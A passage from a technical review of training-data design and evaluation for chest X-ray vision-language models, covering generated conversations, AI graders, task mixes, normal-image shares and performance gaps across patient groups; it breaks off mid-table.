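No published experiment seems to have traced stereotypes from generated medical text into a model trained on it. The closest is *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024), which examined generated text but did not train another model on it. The study had GPT-3 write 3,120 posts about causes of depression, varied the race and gender of the supposed author, and compared the results with posts by people. The generated posts reproduced some of the differences between groups found in the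 human posts.

RadVLM's method would suit such an experiment, because its prompt already includes the patient's gender.

1. **Write matched conversations.** Take 1,000 reports, leave out diseases specific to one sex, and remove any words that reveal the patient's sex. Generate a conversation from each report with the patient labelled female, male and not labelled at all. Repeat each version several times with the same model and settings, to see how much the text varies by chance.
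2. **Compare the text.** Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading mark unsupported diagnoses, causes and advice. Suppose that 30 reports lead to a mention of anxiety only in the female version and 10 only in the male version. If the label made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand experiments.
3. **Train on the text.** Build one full-sized corpus with the patients' real sex in the prompts and another without it. Train several copies of the same vision-language model on each corpus, from different random seeds.
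4. **Test the models.** Use X-rays that radiologists have read independently, and compare the results for men and women. If the gap is consistently wider after training with sex in the prompts, the generator's assumptions have reached the model.

The last two steps are needed even if the conversations never mention the patient's sex. A chest X-ray usually shows it, so a model could still learn to associate a stereotyped answer with images of women. The same design works for race, which image models can also detect.

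Software can help choose which conversations people should read, but it can't replace human readers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an automatic check flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes in models' clinical explanations. It put 1,932 of them in the category "Other", and no clinician confirmed the severity ratings. Leaving sex and race out of the prompt is simpler, and removes little useful information when the answer should come from the image.

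### When the writer also marks the exam

Researchers often have a language model grade conversations because there are too many for radiologists to read. If the same model or a closely related one also wrote the training examples, a high score may partly reflect how well the trained model has learned to imitate the grader's style.

LLaVA-Med's scores from GPT-4 have this weakness. GPT-4 rated its own answer and LLaVA-Med's answer from 1 to 10, and Li and colleagues reported LLaVA-Med's rating as a percentage of GPT-4's. They called GPT-4 a consistent and reliable evaluation tool but did not compare its scores with doctors' judgments.

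RadVLM's test had a similar design. GPT-4o wrote the test conversations and also graded the answers, scoring each conversation from 0 to 10.

| Model | Ordinary conversations | Conversations with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 6.95 | 6.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, the model RadVLM started from | 4.66 | 3.85 |
| RaDialog | 4.57 | 4.09 |
| LLaVA-Med | 4.01 | 3.43 |

RadVLM was the only one of the four models trained on conversations generated in the same way as the test conversations, which gave it an advantage in matching the style and likely content of the expected answers. Those answers could include details from the hospital's records, such as the patient's sex, and the prompt told the grader, GPT-4o, to check for completeness. GPT-4o had the radiologist's report but not the image, so it could detect a contradiction with the report but might mark down a correct observation that the radiologist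 had left out.

Some of RadVLM's lead is probably real, since it also named abnormalities better than RaDialog and CheXagent on a hand-checked test set from Stanford, where a program scored answers by matching keywords. But the score of 6.95 can't show how much of the lead in conversation comes from better reading of X-rays.

A grader from another company would reduce the problem, though models trained on similar text may share preferences. Radiologists could grade a few hundred answers, seeing the image but not the models' names, to check whether the AI grader ranks the models as they do. Questions with definite answers don't need an AI grader. Lotfinia and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, and Vohra used a fixed rule to match diagnoses to a list.

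Builders can also test the grader. They can check whether the score falls when they swap left and right in a correct answer or delete a finding, and whether it stays the same when they reword the answer in a different style. The most useful check may be to rerun the whole conversation test without the images. If RadVLM scored 6 out of 10 that way, most of its original 6.95 would reflect what it can guess from the questions.

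## Setting the mix of tasks

Once the reports, labels, boxes and conversations are ready, the builder joins them into one training file. The builder must decide how many examples of each task to include, how often to repeat the small sets, how many normal images to keep and how many ways to phrase each request. Builders usually state these choices without testing alternatives, so there is little evidence on them.

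### The shares in RadVLM's release

The downloadable version of RadVLM's corpus leaves out the images from Stanford and Alicante. Deperrois and colleagues list its contents by task, and the rows add up to their total of 719,675.

| Task | Different pairs | Times each occurs | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 230,980 | 1 | 230,980 | 32.1% |
| Naming abnormalities | 237,912 | 1 | 237,912 | 33.1% |
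| Locating body regions | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 11.1% |
| Locating a named abnormality | 16,089 | 3 | 48,267 | 6.7% |
| Locating all abnormalities | 15,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 4.2% |
| Locating a phrase | 971 | 3 | 2,913 | 0.4% |
| Conversations | 86,155 | 1 | 86,155 | 12.0% |
| Conversations with boxes | 862 | 4 | 3,448 | 0.5% |

Reports and labels make up 65% of the examples, grounding 22% and conversations 12%. Chest ImaGenome has up to 29 body-region boxes for each of its 242,072 images, about 7 million in all. These could easily have outnumbered all the other examples, so the builders kept roughly 1% of them.

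CARE-X has a very different mix. By Ranjit and colleagues' counts, about 22% of its examples are reports, 4% are grounding, and 74% are questions and labels. Neither team compared its mix with another.

These shares are measured in examples, not tokens, and a report is much longer than a list of abnormalities. Suppose a report has 80 tokens and a list has 12. If training gives every token equal weight, reports supply 87% of the training signal in a corpus with equal numbers of both.

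### Repeating 971 phrases

Repetition raises the MS-CXR phrases' share from 0.15% to 0.40%. This in effect triples their weight in the loss, so the other tasks are less likely to obscure their effect on training.

Showing the model the same examples three times doesn't add any new patients, phrases or boxes. If only 50 of the phrases describe a collapsed lung, the model still has only 50 distinct examples of one, and if an expert drew a box too low, the model trains on that mistake three times. Repetition also makes it easier for the model to memorize the answers.

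The conversations with boxes also draw on MS-CXR, but they pair its boxes with new questions. Across both tasks, MS-CXR boxes appear in 6,361 examples.

More passes through the whole corpus would not change a dataset's share of the mix, unlike repeating that dataset alone. RadVLM's training makes one pass through its corpus. CARE-X's main fine-tuning stage makes three, but the 815 MS-CXR phrases still make up less than 0.02% of its mix.

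### Training tasks together or alone

Deperrois and colleagues also trained a separate model on each task, with the same settings, and compared these models with the full RadVLM. The table adds the number of training examples for each task, including repetitions, calculated from the full corpus. RadGraph F1 measures how well two reports agree on findings and body parts.

| Task | Examples | Measure | Trained alone | Trained together |
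|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 410,712 | RadGraph F1 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| | | GREEN | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| Naming abnormalities | 428,939 | F1 | 41.5 | 48.4 |
| Locating body regions | 80,000 | mAP | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| Locating a named abnormality | 48,267 | mAP | 27.1 | 35.7 |
| Locating a phrase | 11,869 | mAP | 64.6 | 82.8 |
| Conversations | 80,312 | GPT-4o's score | 6.28 | 6.95 |
| Conversations with boxes | 12,332 | GPT-4o's score | 5.66 | 6.55 |

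Training on all the tasks together improved performance on every task except report writing. The 18-point gain in phrase grounding is too large to attribute to a small test set. Deperrois and colleagues think the grounding tasks complement each other and prevent overfitting, and that reports contain enough information for a model to learn report writing from them alone.

The comparison can't show that variety caused the gains, because the full model also saw far more data. It trained on about 1.1 million examples, 93 times as many as the phrase model if that model used the same repetitions. Some of the additional examples closely resembled the test task, since the conversations with boxes contain phrases and boxes from the same two datasets.

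Overlap might also explain the result for naming abnormalities. This task already had the most examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its gain of 6.9 points. But the full model had also trained on the reports the labels came from, which include details and doubts that the labels leave out.

A fairer test would train the phrase model for as many steps as the full one, then add the other tasks one at a time while keeping the total fixed. Without such a test, the ablation supports including all the tasks, but not any particular proportions.

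In RaDialog, too, additional tasks had little effect on report writing. Pellegrini and colleagues compared models trained only on reports with models trained on all ten tasks. Training on all ten slightly lowered a clinical F1 score for reports, from 39.4 to 38.6 in one design and from 39.7 to 39.2 in the other. It also raised the second design's accuracy at naming the projection from 8.0% to 97.1%, a large gain that is unsurprising because the report-only model had not been trained on that task.

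Sharing the same weights across all tasks may not be best for locating abnormalities. *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) compares one shared set of added weights with a design with separate weights for each task. On two public sets of breast ultrasound images, the shared version scored a detection F1 of 0.20 and the separate version 0.13. Refining the separate weights one task at a time then raised the score to 0.27. This suggests training on all tasks first and specializing afterwards, although the gain may come partly from the extra training.

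It also seems worth keeping general images and text in the mix. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), training on only medical data did consistently worse than training on both medical and general data.

### When the data stay the same

Two experiments avoid the problem of unequal data by changing the training objective. One, the CARE-X experiment, added a box predictor, which also raised scores from 52.6 to 80.8 for body regions and from 36.7 to 61.3 for PadChest-GR phrases. The same version had additional classifiers, and the sensitivity of its written answers about whether an image showed an abnormality rose from 89.5% to 93.2%, with almost no change in precision. A builder with few bounding boxes may therefore gain more from a better loss than from repeating the boxes.

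*Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) compared nine methods of training an image encoder on the same 100,000 MIMIC-CXR studies. Some training objectives involved matching images with text (contrastive learning), and others involved generating the text (captioning). Each objective applied to either whole images or regions, and four of the nine methods combined two objectives. The researchers then kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network on top of it for each task.

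No objective was best at every task. Among the single objectives, matching regions with phrases was best for locating abnormalities (mAP 6.6, against 5.0 for the best whole-image objective), while matching whole images with reports was best for naming diseases (AUROC 0.653, against 0.635 for the best region-based objective).

Combining objectives sometimes lowered performance. On Stanford reports, which none of the models had trained on, the model trained with region captioning alone had a RadGraph F1 of 18.0. Adding whole-image captioning raised the score to 19.1, but adding whole-image matching lowered it to 12.3. RadVLM's gains from joint training may therefore not extend to every added task. However, Musinguzi and colleagues tested encoder training, not the proportions of an instruction corpus, and they warn that the ranking could change if the encoder were fine-tuned as well.

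### How many ways to ask

RaDialog uses ten wordings for each task, and each wording occurs about 5,800 times on average, so the model gets far more practice with answering than with the different ways a doctor might ask.

The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Deperrois and colleagues found that CheXagent listed abnormalities only when the request included all the possible labels. It also struggled to identify them all at once, although it had done well on yes-or-no questions and short lists. Outside medicine, *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) varied the share of open-ended questions. Accuracy on open-ended questions was highest when they made up 80% of the mix, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell.

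However many wordings the builder chooses, a program should pick one at random, regardless of the answer, so that the wording gives no clue. RadVLM's requests to locate a named abnormality always give a clue, because the abnormality is known to be there. The model learns that there may be nothing to mark from the requests to locate all abnormalities, "if any".

### How normal answers shift the model

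Suppose that X-rays show a disease clearly, faintly or not at all, in these proportions:

| Sign in the image | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 1% |
| Faint | 30% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 89% |

A well-trained model combines the image with how common the disease was in the corpus. If $p$ is the share of training images with the disease, the odds that a patient has it are

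$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{frequency of the sign in patients with the disease}}{\text{frequency of the sign in patients without it}}$$

For a faint sign, the second fraction is 3. If half the images in a corpus show the disease, the odds of disease are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If only a fifth show it, the odds are 0.75 to 1, or 43%. For the same image, a model that writes the more probable answer would report the disease if trained on the first corpus and "no abnormality" if trained on the second.

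| Training images with the disease | Probability, faint sign | Probability, no sign | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 98% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The model's ability to read the images is the same in every row. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model trained on the 20% corpus would find 30 of them and raise about 10 false alarms. The one trained on the 50% corpus would find 45 and raise about 105. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed case is, so the builder should choose the share for the intended use. The same shift can occur separately in each patient group.

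Most answers in Rad-ReStruct, a set of detailed questions about X-ray findings, are negative, so Pellegrini and colleagues trained RaDialog on equal numbers of positive and negative examples for each type of question. A version of RaDialog trained only on reports almost always answered no, with a precision of 98.1% and a sensitivity of 28.8%. The version trained on all tasks, including the balanced questions, had a precision of 61.8% and a sensitivity of 41.6%. F1 alone would not have shown this change, since it rose only from 28.7 to 29.5. The change can't be attributed to balancing alone, because the first version had never trained on these questions.

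### Experiments on the share of normal text

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of normal chest X-rays in an instruction corpus while keeping everything else fixed. The closest one used chest CT. Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation*, found that normal text supplied about 90% of the training signal. Their model began to ignore the scan and produce typical report text instead, usually within four passes through the data. When they trained on positive findings only, the model kept working for more than 15 passes. The finished model, which included several other changes, reached an F1 of 0.429, against 0.414 for the previous best.

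This suggests that too much normal text can do harm, but the comparison is only between 90% and none, so the best share could lie anywhere in between. The size of the problem also depends on how one counts normal text. In *Med3D-R1*, Lai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of CT reports and found only 1.22 normal sentences for each abnormal one. They were more concerned about the order, because the normal sentences tend to come first and may lead the model to keep writing normal findings.

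*SemEnrich* (2026) takes the opposite approach and puts normal findings back into reports that omit them. It changed 58.8% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports, adding an average of 1.2 sentences to each, and inserted "normal heart size" into 22.0% of all reports. This makes the reports more uniform, but it is especially risky for heart size because radiologists often leave an enlarged heart unmentioned.

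Outside medicine, *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) kept the amount of training data fixed while varying the proportions of two reasoning styles. The model used a style more often when that style made up more of the data, and some of this tendency remained after reinforcement learning. A similar experiment on X-rays could use 100,000 pairs with 30%, 50% or 70% normal images, and report sensitivity and the false positive rate for each mix.

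Giving a finished model a blank image is a quick way to see its default answer. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and CheXagent produced reports with no abnormal findings, while MedVersa and several others invented some. None had learned to reject the image. The test doesn't show whether the mix of tasks caused the difference, since the models differ in many other ways.

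### Changing the weights or the threshold

A builder can also keep all the normal images and make them count for less. Lai and colleagues multiply the loss on every word of an abnormal sentence by a fixed factor greater than one. Ranjit and colleagues use focal loss for CARE-X's classifiers, which, leaving out a constant, is

$$-(1-q)^2 \log q$$

where $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. An easy normal image with $q = 0.9$ keeps only 1% of its ordinary loss, whereas a doubtful one with $q = 0.5$ keeps 25%. Training then concentrates on the difficult images, whether normal or abnormal.

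Weighting helps most with rare findings. In *SURE-Med* (2025), it more than doubled the F1 score for consolidation in reports on MIMIC-CXR images, but it made little difference to the scores for enlarged heart and support devices, which are common, and sometimes lowered them slightly.

*LLM-Bootstrapped Targeted Finding Guidance for Factual MLLM-based Medical Report Generation* (2026) corrects for frequency more directly. During training, it adds $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the first fraction in the odds formula above, to a classifier's raw score for each finding. The classifier then only has to learn the part that depends on the image. Without the added term, its scores behave as if half the patients had the finding.

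A hospital that uses a separate classifier can also adjust the balance between sensitivity and false positives after training. When Ranjit and colleagues raised CARE-X's decision threshold for "abnormal" from 0.5 to 0.6, sensitivity fell from 94.3% to 85.5% and the false positive rate fell from 34.4% to 18.7%. A model that only writes text has no such threshold, so the share of normal examples in its corpus matters much more.

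## Measuring differences between patient groups

Researchers look for unequal performance by testing a trained model on each patient group separately. Most of these tests are done on classifiers, which give a score for each finding, because a score is easier to mark right or wrong than a written report.

### Sick patients called healthy

In an early large comparison, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*). They measured how often a classifier labeled patients with a disease "No Finding". This is the false positive rate for the "No Finding" label, so a false positive here means that the classifier missed a disease.

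On the Boston images, the classifiers gave more false all-clears to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often even higher for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, a later reanalysis, found that the rate differed by 12.2 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served combinations of race and sex. Chance alone would produce a difference of only about 1.7 points, or roughly 3.6 after allowing for patients with several images.

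The pattern was reversed in the NIH images, where men and patients over 80 received the most false all-clears. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the test set had very few patients over 80, and that the NIH hospital admits people only if they have an illness its researchers are studying.

Groups with more false all-clears usually had fewer false alarms. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifiers underdiagnose some groups selectively, since random errors would raise both rates. But the same pattern appears whenever a model gives lower disease scores to all patients in one group, sick or healthy.

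Which group is worst served also depends on the measure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 younger patients and 700 of 1,000 older patients are ill. A model wrongly labels 30% of the ill younger patients and 20% of the ill older ones as healthy, and correctly labels 80% of the healthy younger patients and 60% of the healthy older ones. It misses a larger share of the ill patients in the younger group. But only 60 of the 700 younger patients it labels healthy are ill (9%), compared with 140 of 320 older patients (44%). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal for both age and sex.

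### CheXzero compared with radiologists

Yang and colleagues ran similar tests on CheXzero, a vision-language model that had learned from the images and reports in MIMIC-CXR without any labels for findings. CheXzero checks for pneumonia by calculating whether the image matches "The patient has pneumonia" better than "The patient has no pneumonia", rather than by writing an answer.

The comparison between CheXzero and three radiologists used 666 Stanford images, with reference answers from other radiologists who had read the images themselves. CheXzero's AUROC was 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity, which matched or beat the three radiologists. But it missed each of the three findings at rates that differed more between patient groups than theirs did. The groups compared were women and men, patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, Black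 and White patients, and Black women and White men.

The published p-values make these results look more certain than they are. One p-value is about $10^{-206}$, which 666 images can't support. The test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate observations. If the test images resemble the rest of CheXpert, only about 36 of them come from Black patients, and fewer of those show any given finding.

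In the Boston dataset, Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero wrongly reported no abnormality more often for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. This error rate was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The number of images tested matches the size of the whole dataset, so the test seems to include images that CheXzero was trained on.

The researchers then tested 48 findings in 39,053 PadChest images that physicians had labelled. For 31 of the findings, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 points between women and men, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults.

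The age differences are too large and common to dismiss, but small samples could account for many of the sex differences. Suppose each finding appeared in 100 women and 100 men, and the model's true sensitivity was 75% for both. Chance alone would then produce a gap above 5 points for about 20 of the 48 findings. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. If half of those came from each sex, the margin of error would be roughly 17 points either way, much wider than the published interval of 22.5 to 26.0.

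Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a label-trained classifier whose overall AUROC for "No Finding" was almost the same. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on Boston test images, but the classifier generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets. Training on reports instead of labels therefore doesn't reliably make a model fairer.

### Predicting race from an X-ray

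A model can use a patient's race only if the image contains some sign of it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 480 Boston images balanced by sex, age and race. They left CheXzero unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of each image. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 for identifying Black patients, 0.92 for identifying women and 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40. Three radiologists identified sex fairly well from the same images, but their guesses about race were barely better than chance.

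Other models also contain information about race. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting race from the features of a network trained on Stanford images. Bhosale and colleagues applied an existing race predictor to images from a Boston hospital whose data it had not been trained on and got an AUROC of 0.89, so the predictor can't have relied only on clues specific to one hospital.

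Nobody has fully explained which features of the image make this possible. The result doesn't show that a model uses race when detecting disease. Yang and colleagues suggest it may explain the gaps they found, but they did not remove the information about race and test again.

### The same AUROC, different errors

Suppose that a model scores two groups of patients. In group A, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher. The AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages, which is 2 in both groups:

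$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The following results use a decision threshold of 1 for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy patients | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score, ill patients | 2 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% |
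| Missed cases per 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms among the same 1,000 | 143 | 278 |

Group A has more missed cases, but group B has almost twice as many false alarms, so neither group is clearly better off. Setting group B's threshold to 1.5 would make the error rates equal without retraining.

A real classifier for enlarged hearts shows the same pattern. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients in CheXpert Plus. The sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 43% for White patients, so the model missed the finding more often in White patients. The false positive rates were 11% and 6%, respectively.

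### Testing 117 classifiers

Mahshad Lotfinia and colleagues compared 117 chest X-ray classifiers in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* to find out how common this pattern is. They took nine public image encoders, left them unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on each one for each of 13 findings. They gave each classifier a single threshold, set to reach 80% sensitivity on validation images.

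For each model, the researchers measured the difference between the race groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference would be above zero even if the model performed equally well for everyone, because each group's value comes from a limited number of patients. The researchers therefore estimated how large the difference would be by chance and reported both figures.

| Differences between race groups | Boston | Stanford |
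|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference, false alarms per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. At Stanford, Black patients most often had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity. This is consistent with the underdiagnosis in the earlier studies, but it suggests that much of that underdiagnosis comes from the shared threshold rather than a weaker ability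 to recognize disease in these patients.

Combining the hospitals' images would have changed the conclusion, because 40 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC between races on the pooled set. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Researchers should report test results for each hospital separately.

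The researchers also checked whether it matters that one patient can have many images. They randomly reassigned race among the patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false positive rate 52% of the time. When they kept each patient's images together, this fell to 5%, the correct rate.

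The models may still rank some groups better than others, even though the AUROC differences weren't significant. In Boston, a gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. In a separate check, the researchers added noise to one group's scores until the median AUROC gap was 0.078, and their test detected the difference only 64% of the time.

Age was an exception to the main result. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant age difference in AUROC, and 116 had a significant age difference in false positive rate. Changing the threshold alone wouldn't fix a model that ranks one age group's images less accurately. Sex differences in AUROC were rare and appeared only in PadChest, mainly for enlarged hearts, where the models did better for women.

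### Pretraining on race-balanced images

The same study tested 299 more models to see whether the encoder's training causes the race gap. The researchers trained 22 encoders on Boston X-rays, using different methods and selections of data, and added one encoder with random weights. They again trained 13 classifiers on each encoder. None of the 299 models had a significant race difference in AUROC at either hospital, but 259 had a significant race difference in false positive rate in Boston, and 140 did at Stanford.

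For the race-balanced version, the researchers took 5,576 images from each of five categories: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and other. They trained other encoders on reports with words for race, sex and age removed, or on reports that included a sentence stating all three. The table gives the difference in false positive rate, averaged over the two hospitals.

| Encoder's training data | Models with a significant race difference | Median difference, percentage points |
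|---|---|---|
| Boston images in their original proportions | 146 of 156 | 8.9 |
| Race-balanced images | 75 of 78 | 9.6 |
| Reports without demographic words | 25 of 26 | 9.2 |
| Reports stating race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 10.2 |
| None (random weights) | 13 of 13 | 9.3 |

The encoder in the last row had never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned a bias from them, yet its classifiers had about the same gap. The gap probably comes from the images, the labels or the training of the final classifiers.

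This doesn't rule out benefits from a balanced instruction corpus. The researchers balanced only the data for the encoders and trained all the final classifiers on the usual mix of patients. The balanced set was also much smaller, with 27,880 images compared with 180,300 in the set that kept the original proportions.

### Conflicting results for written reports

A report-writing model has no visible threshold, but it still either mentions a finding or leaves it out. If it mentions fluid on weaker evidence in one group, that group will have fewer missed cases and more false alarms, as in the example above. Most studies of generated reports compare each report with the radiologist's and average the scores by group rather than measuring these two rates, and their results conflict.

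In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that writes reports from Boston X-rays and another that summarizes existing reports. Both models scored higher on word overlap with the reference text for women, patients under 65 and Black patients. But a clinical score based on 14 findings was higher for women, older patients and White patients in 15 of 18 comparisons.

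Bhosale and colleagues compared several existing report-writing models, including LLaVA-Rad, MedGemma and CheXagent, on Boston X-rays. White patients were the largest group in the training data, but none of the models scored highest for them. Nearly all scored highest for Black patients, on both word overlap and GREEN, the score based on clinical errors.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, found no significant difference by sex, age or race in the performance of their model, UniRG-CXR, and describe that performance as equitable. But the test used only 200 Stanford studies, and some differences were large. On the reciprocal of RadCliQ, for which higher is better, the model scored 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for other women.

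A gap of that size would matter if it were real. On a separate set of 11,815 studies, UniRG-CXR beat MedGemma by 0.19, which the researchers reported as a highly significant improvement. The 200 Stanford studies probably include only about 36 from women who were not White, so the test can't show whether the model serves them equally well.

The Boston test used by Bhosale and colleagues was larger but had only 51 samples from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients, compared with 1,381 from White patients. LLaVA-Rad's GREEN score differed by up to 8.0 points between race groups. If individual report scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for the 51 Hispanic samples would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Bhosale and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are wide.

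A small gap can also mean that a model performs equally badly for every group. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 1.9 points between racial groups on GREEN, but its overall score was 16.1, compared with 35.8 for LLaVA-Rad. The overall score should always be reported with the gap.

### Why the scores disagree

A model's report can have high word overlap with the radiologist's and still miss the only important finding. In the invented examples below, overlap is the share of words in the radiologist's report that also appear in the model's.

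| Radiologist's report | Model's report | Word overlap | Findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size is normal. Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. | Heart size is normal. No left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. | 90% | 1 of 1 |
| Moderate right effusion with adjacent atelectasis. The heart is enlarged. | Cardiomegaly. Right pleural fluid and basal collapse. | 10% | 0 of 3 |

Groups with short, standard reports therefore have an advantage on word overlap. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that scores tended to fall as the reference reports got longer. Reports for older patients averaged 62.9 words, compared with 60.2 for younger ones. The correlation between length and score was weak (-0.21), so length explains only part of the difference in scores between the two groups.

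Clinical scores are often higher for groups with more disease. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in every group. If 10% of the patients in a group have the finding, F1 is 0.59. If 40% have it, F1 is 0.82. The model detects the finding equally well in both groups, but a larger share of its positive calls are correct in the second. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that clinical scores tended to be higher for reports with more positive labels. This could help explain why older patients did better on the clinical score and worse on word overlap.

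Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by counting missed findings and false alarms separately for each group. They can run a report labeller on the generated reports and compare the results with radiologists' readings of the images, not with the original reports.

### Weighing the explanations

Label errors probably contribute to the age differences, since report labellers are less accurate for older patients. Label errors are a less convincing main explanation for the differences between CheXzero and the radiologists, because CheXzero was trained without labels for findings and radiologists produced the Stanford reference answers from the images. Omissions in the original reports could still have affected CheXzero's training.

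*From Detection to Mitigation* found that radiologists disagreed about similar shares of images in each patient group, and concluded that noisy labels were unlikely to be a major cause of bias. This is weak evidence, because disagreement between people reading the same image doesn't measure how often a hospital report leaves out a finding or a labeller misreads the report.

Differences in how common a disease is, known as its prevalence, are a more promising explanation for the race gaps. If a model can recognize the group, it can lower its training loss by giving higher scores to the group with more disease. In the bell-curve example, suppose that 20% of group A's training images and 40% of group B's show the disease. A well-trained model would shift group B's scores by

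$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.49$$

The difference in brackets is the change in the log odds of disease. Each additional point on the score raises the log odds by 2, so the factor of one half converts this change into points. This gives almost exactly the shift of 0.5 in the example and leaves the AUROC within each group unchanged.

The enlarged-heart classifier fits this explanation. Its published rates imply that about 21% of the Black patients' test images and 14% of the White patients' showed an enlarged heart. The classifier had both higher sensitivity and more false alarms for Black patients, the group with more disease. But this is one finding from one hospital, and sicker patients could also have more obvious signs of disease.

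Disease prevalence can also distort the measurement. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports a race gap of 8.7 points in the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure rises with the share of patients who have the disease. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), researchers resampled the test images to represent groups equally while holding prevalence steady.

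Patients' ages explain most of the differences between insurance groups. In the study of 117 classifiers, 81% of the images from Medicare patients came from people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid patients. When patients were compared within age bands, no model had a significant difference in AUROC between insurance groups, and only 18 still had a significant difference in false positive rate. Age explains much less of the gap between racial groups, which remained significant in 103 models after the same comparison.

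Why models do worse for some ages is less clear. Rafferty and Rajan found the highest AUROC for patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets they tested, and better performance for men than for women. They attribute such differences to underrepresentation, but women supply half of PadChest's images and patients over 60 about 62%. Older patients' additional illnesses may make their images harder to read.

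Projection and equipment can also affect groups differently. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a hospital where inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two sets of images apart perfectly, and pneumonia rates differed between them. If one patient group more often had X-rays in the emergency department, a model could treat that group differently without recognizing anything about the patients. Among the 117 classifiers, the race gap in false positive rate remained significant in 102 after the researchers separated the two projections, and in 88 when they held hospital, projection and age fixed. Smaller groups may explain some of that drop, so projection and age seem to account for only part of the race gap.

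Evidence is mixed on whether models use demographic shortcuts, meaning that they treat signs of race or sex as clues to disease. Models can recognize race, so a shortcut is possible. But changing the encoder's training data, even by adding race to every report, made little difference to the gap between racial groups. The final classifiers could still have learned to use race, because they were trained on labels with different disease rates in each group. The best-supported explanation for the racial gap is therefore that scores are shifted between groups while the same threshold is applied to everyone. Differences in disease prevalence are one likely cause of that shift. For age, at least some models also seem worse at recognizing disease in some groups than in others.

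### Which studies changed the training data

Seyyed-Kalantari, Yang, Rafferty and Rajan, and Liu and their colleagues compared groups without deliberately changing each group's share of the training data. Their results can show that a model performs unequally across groups, but not that the mix of patients in the training data caused the difference. Four other studies did change the data.

| Study | Change | Result |
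|---|---|---|
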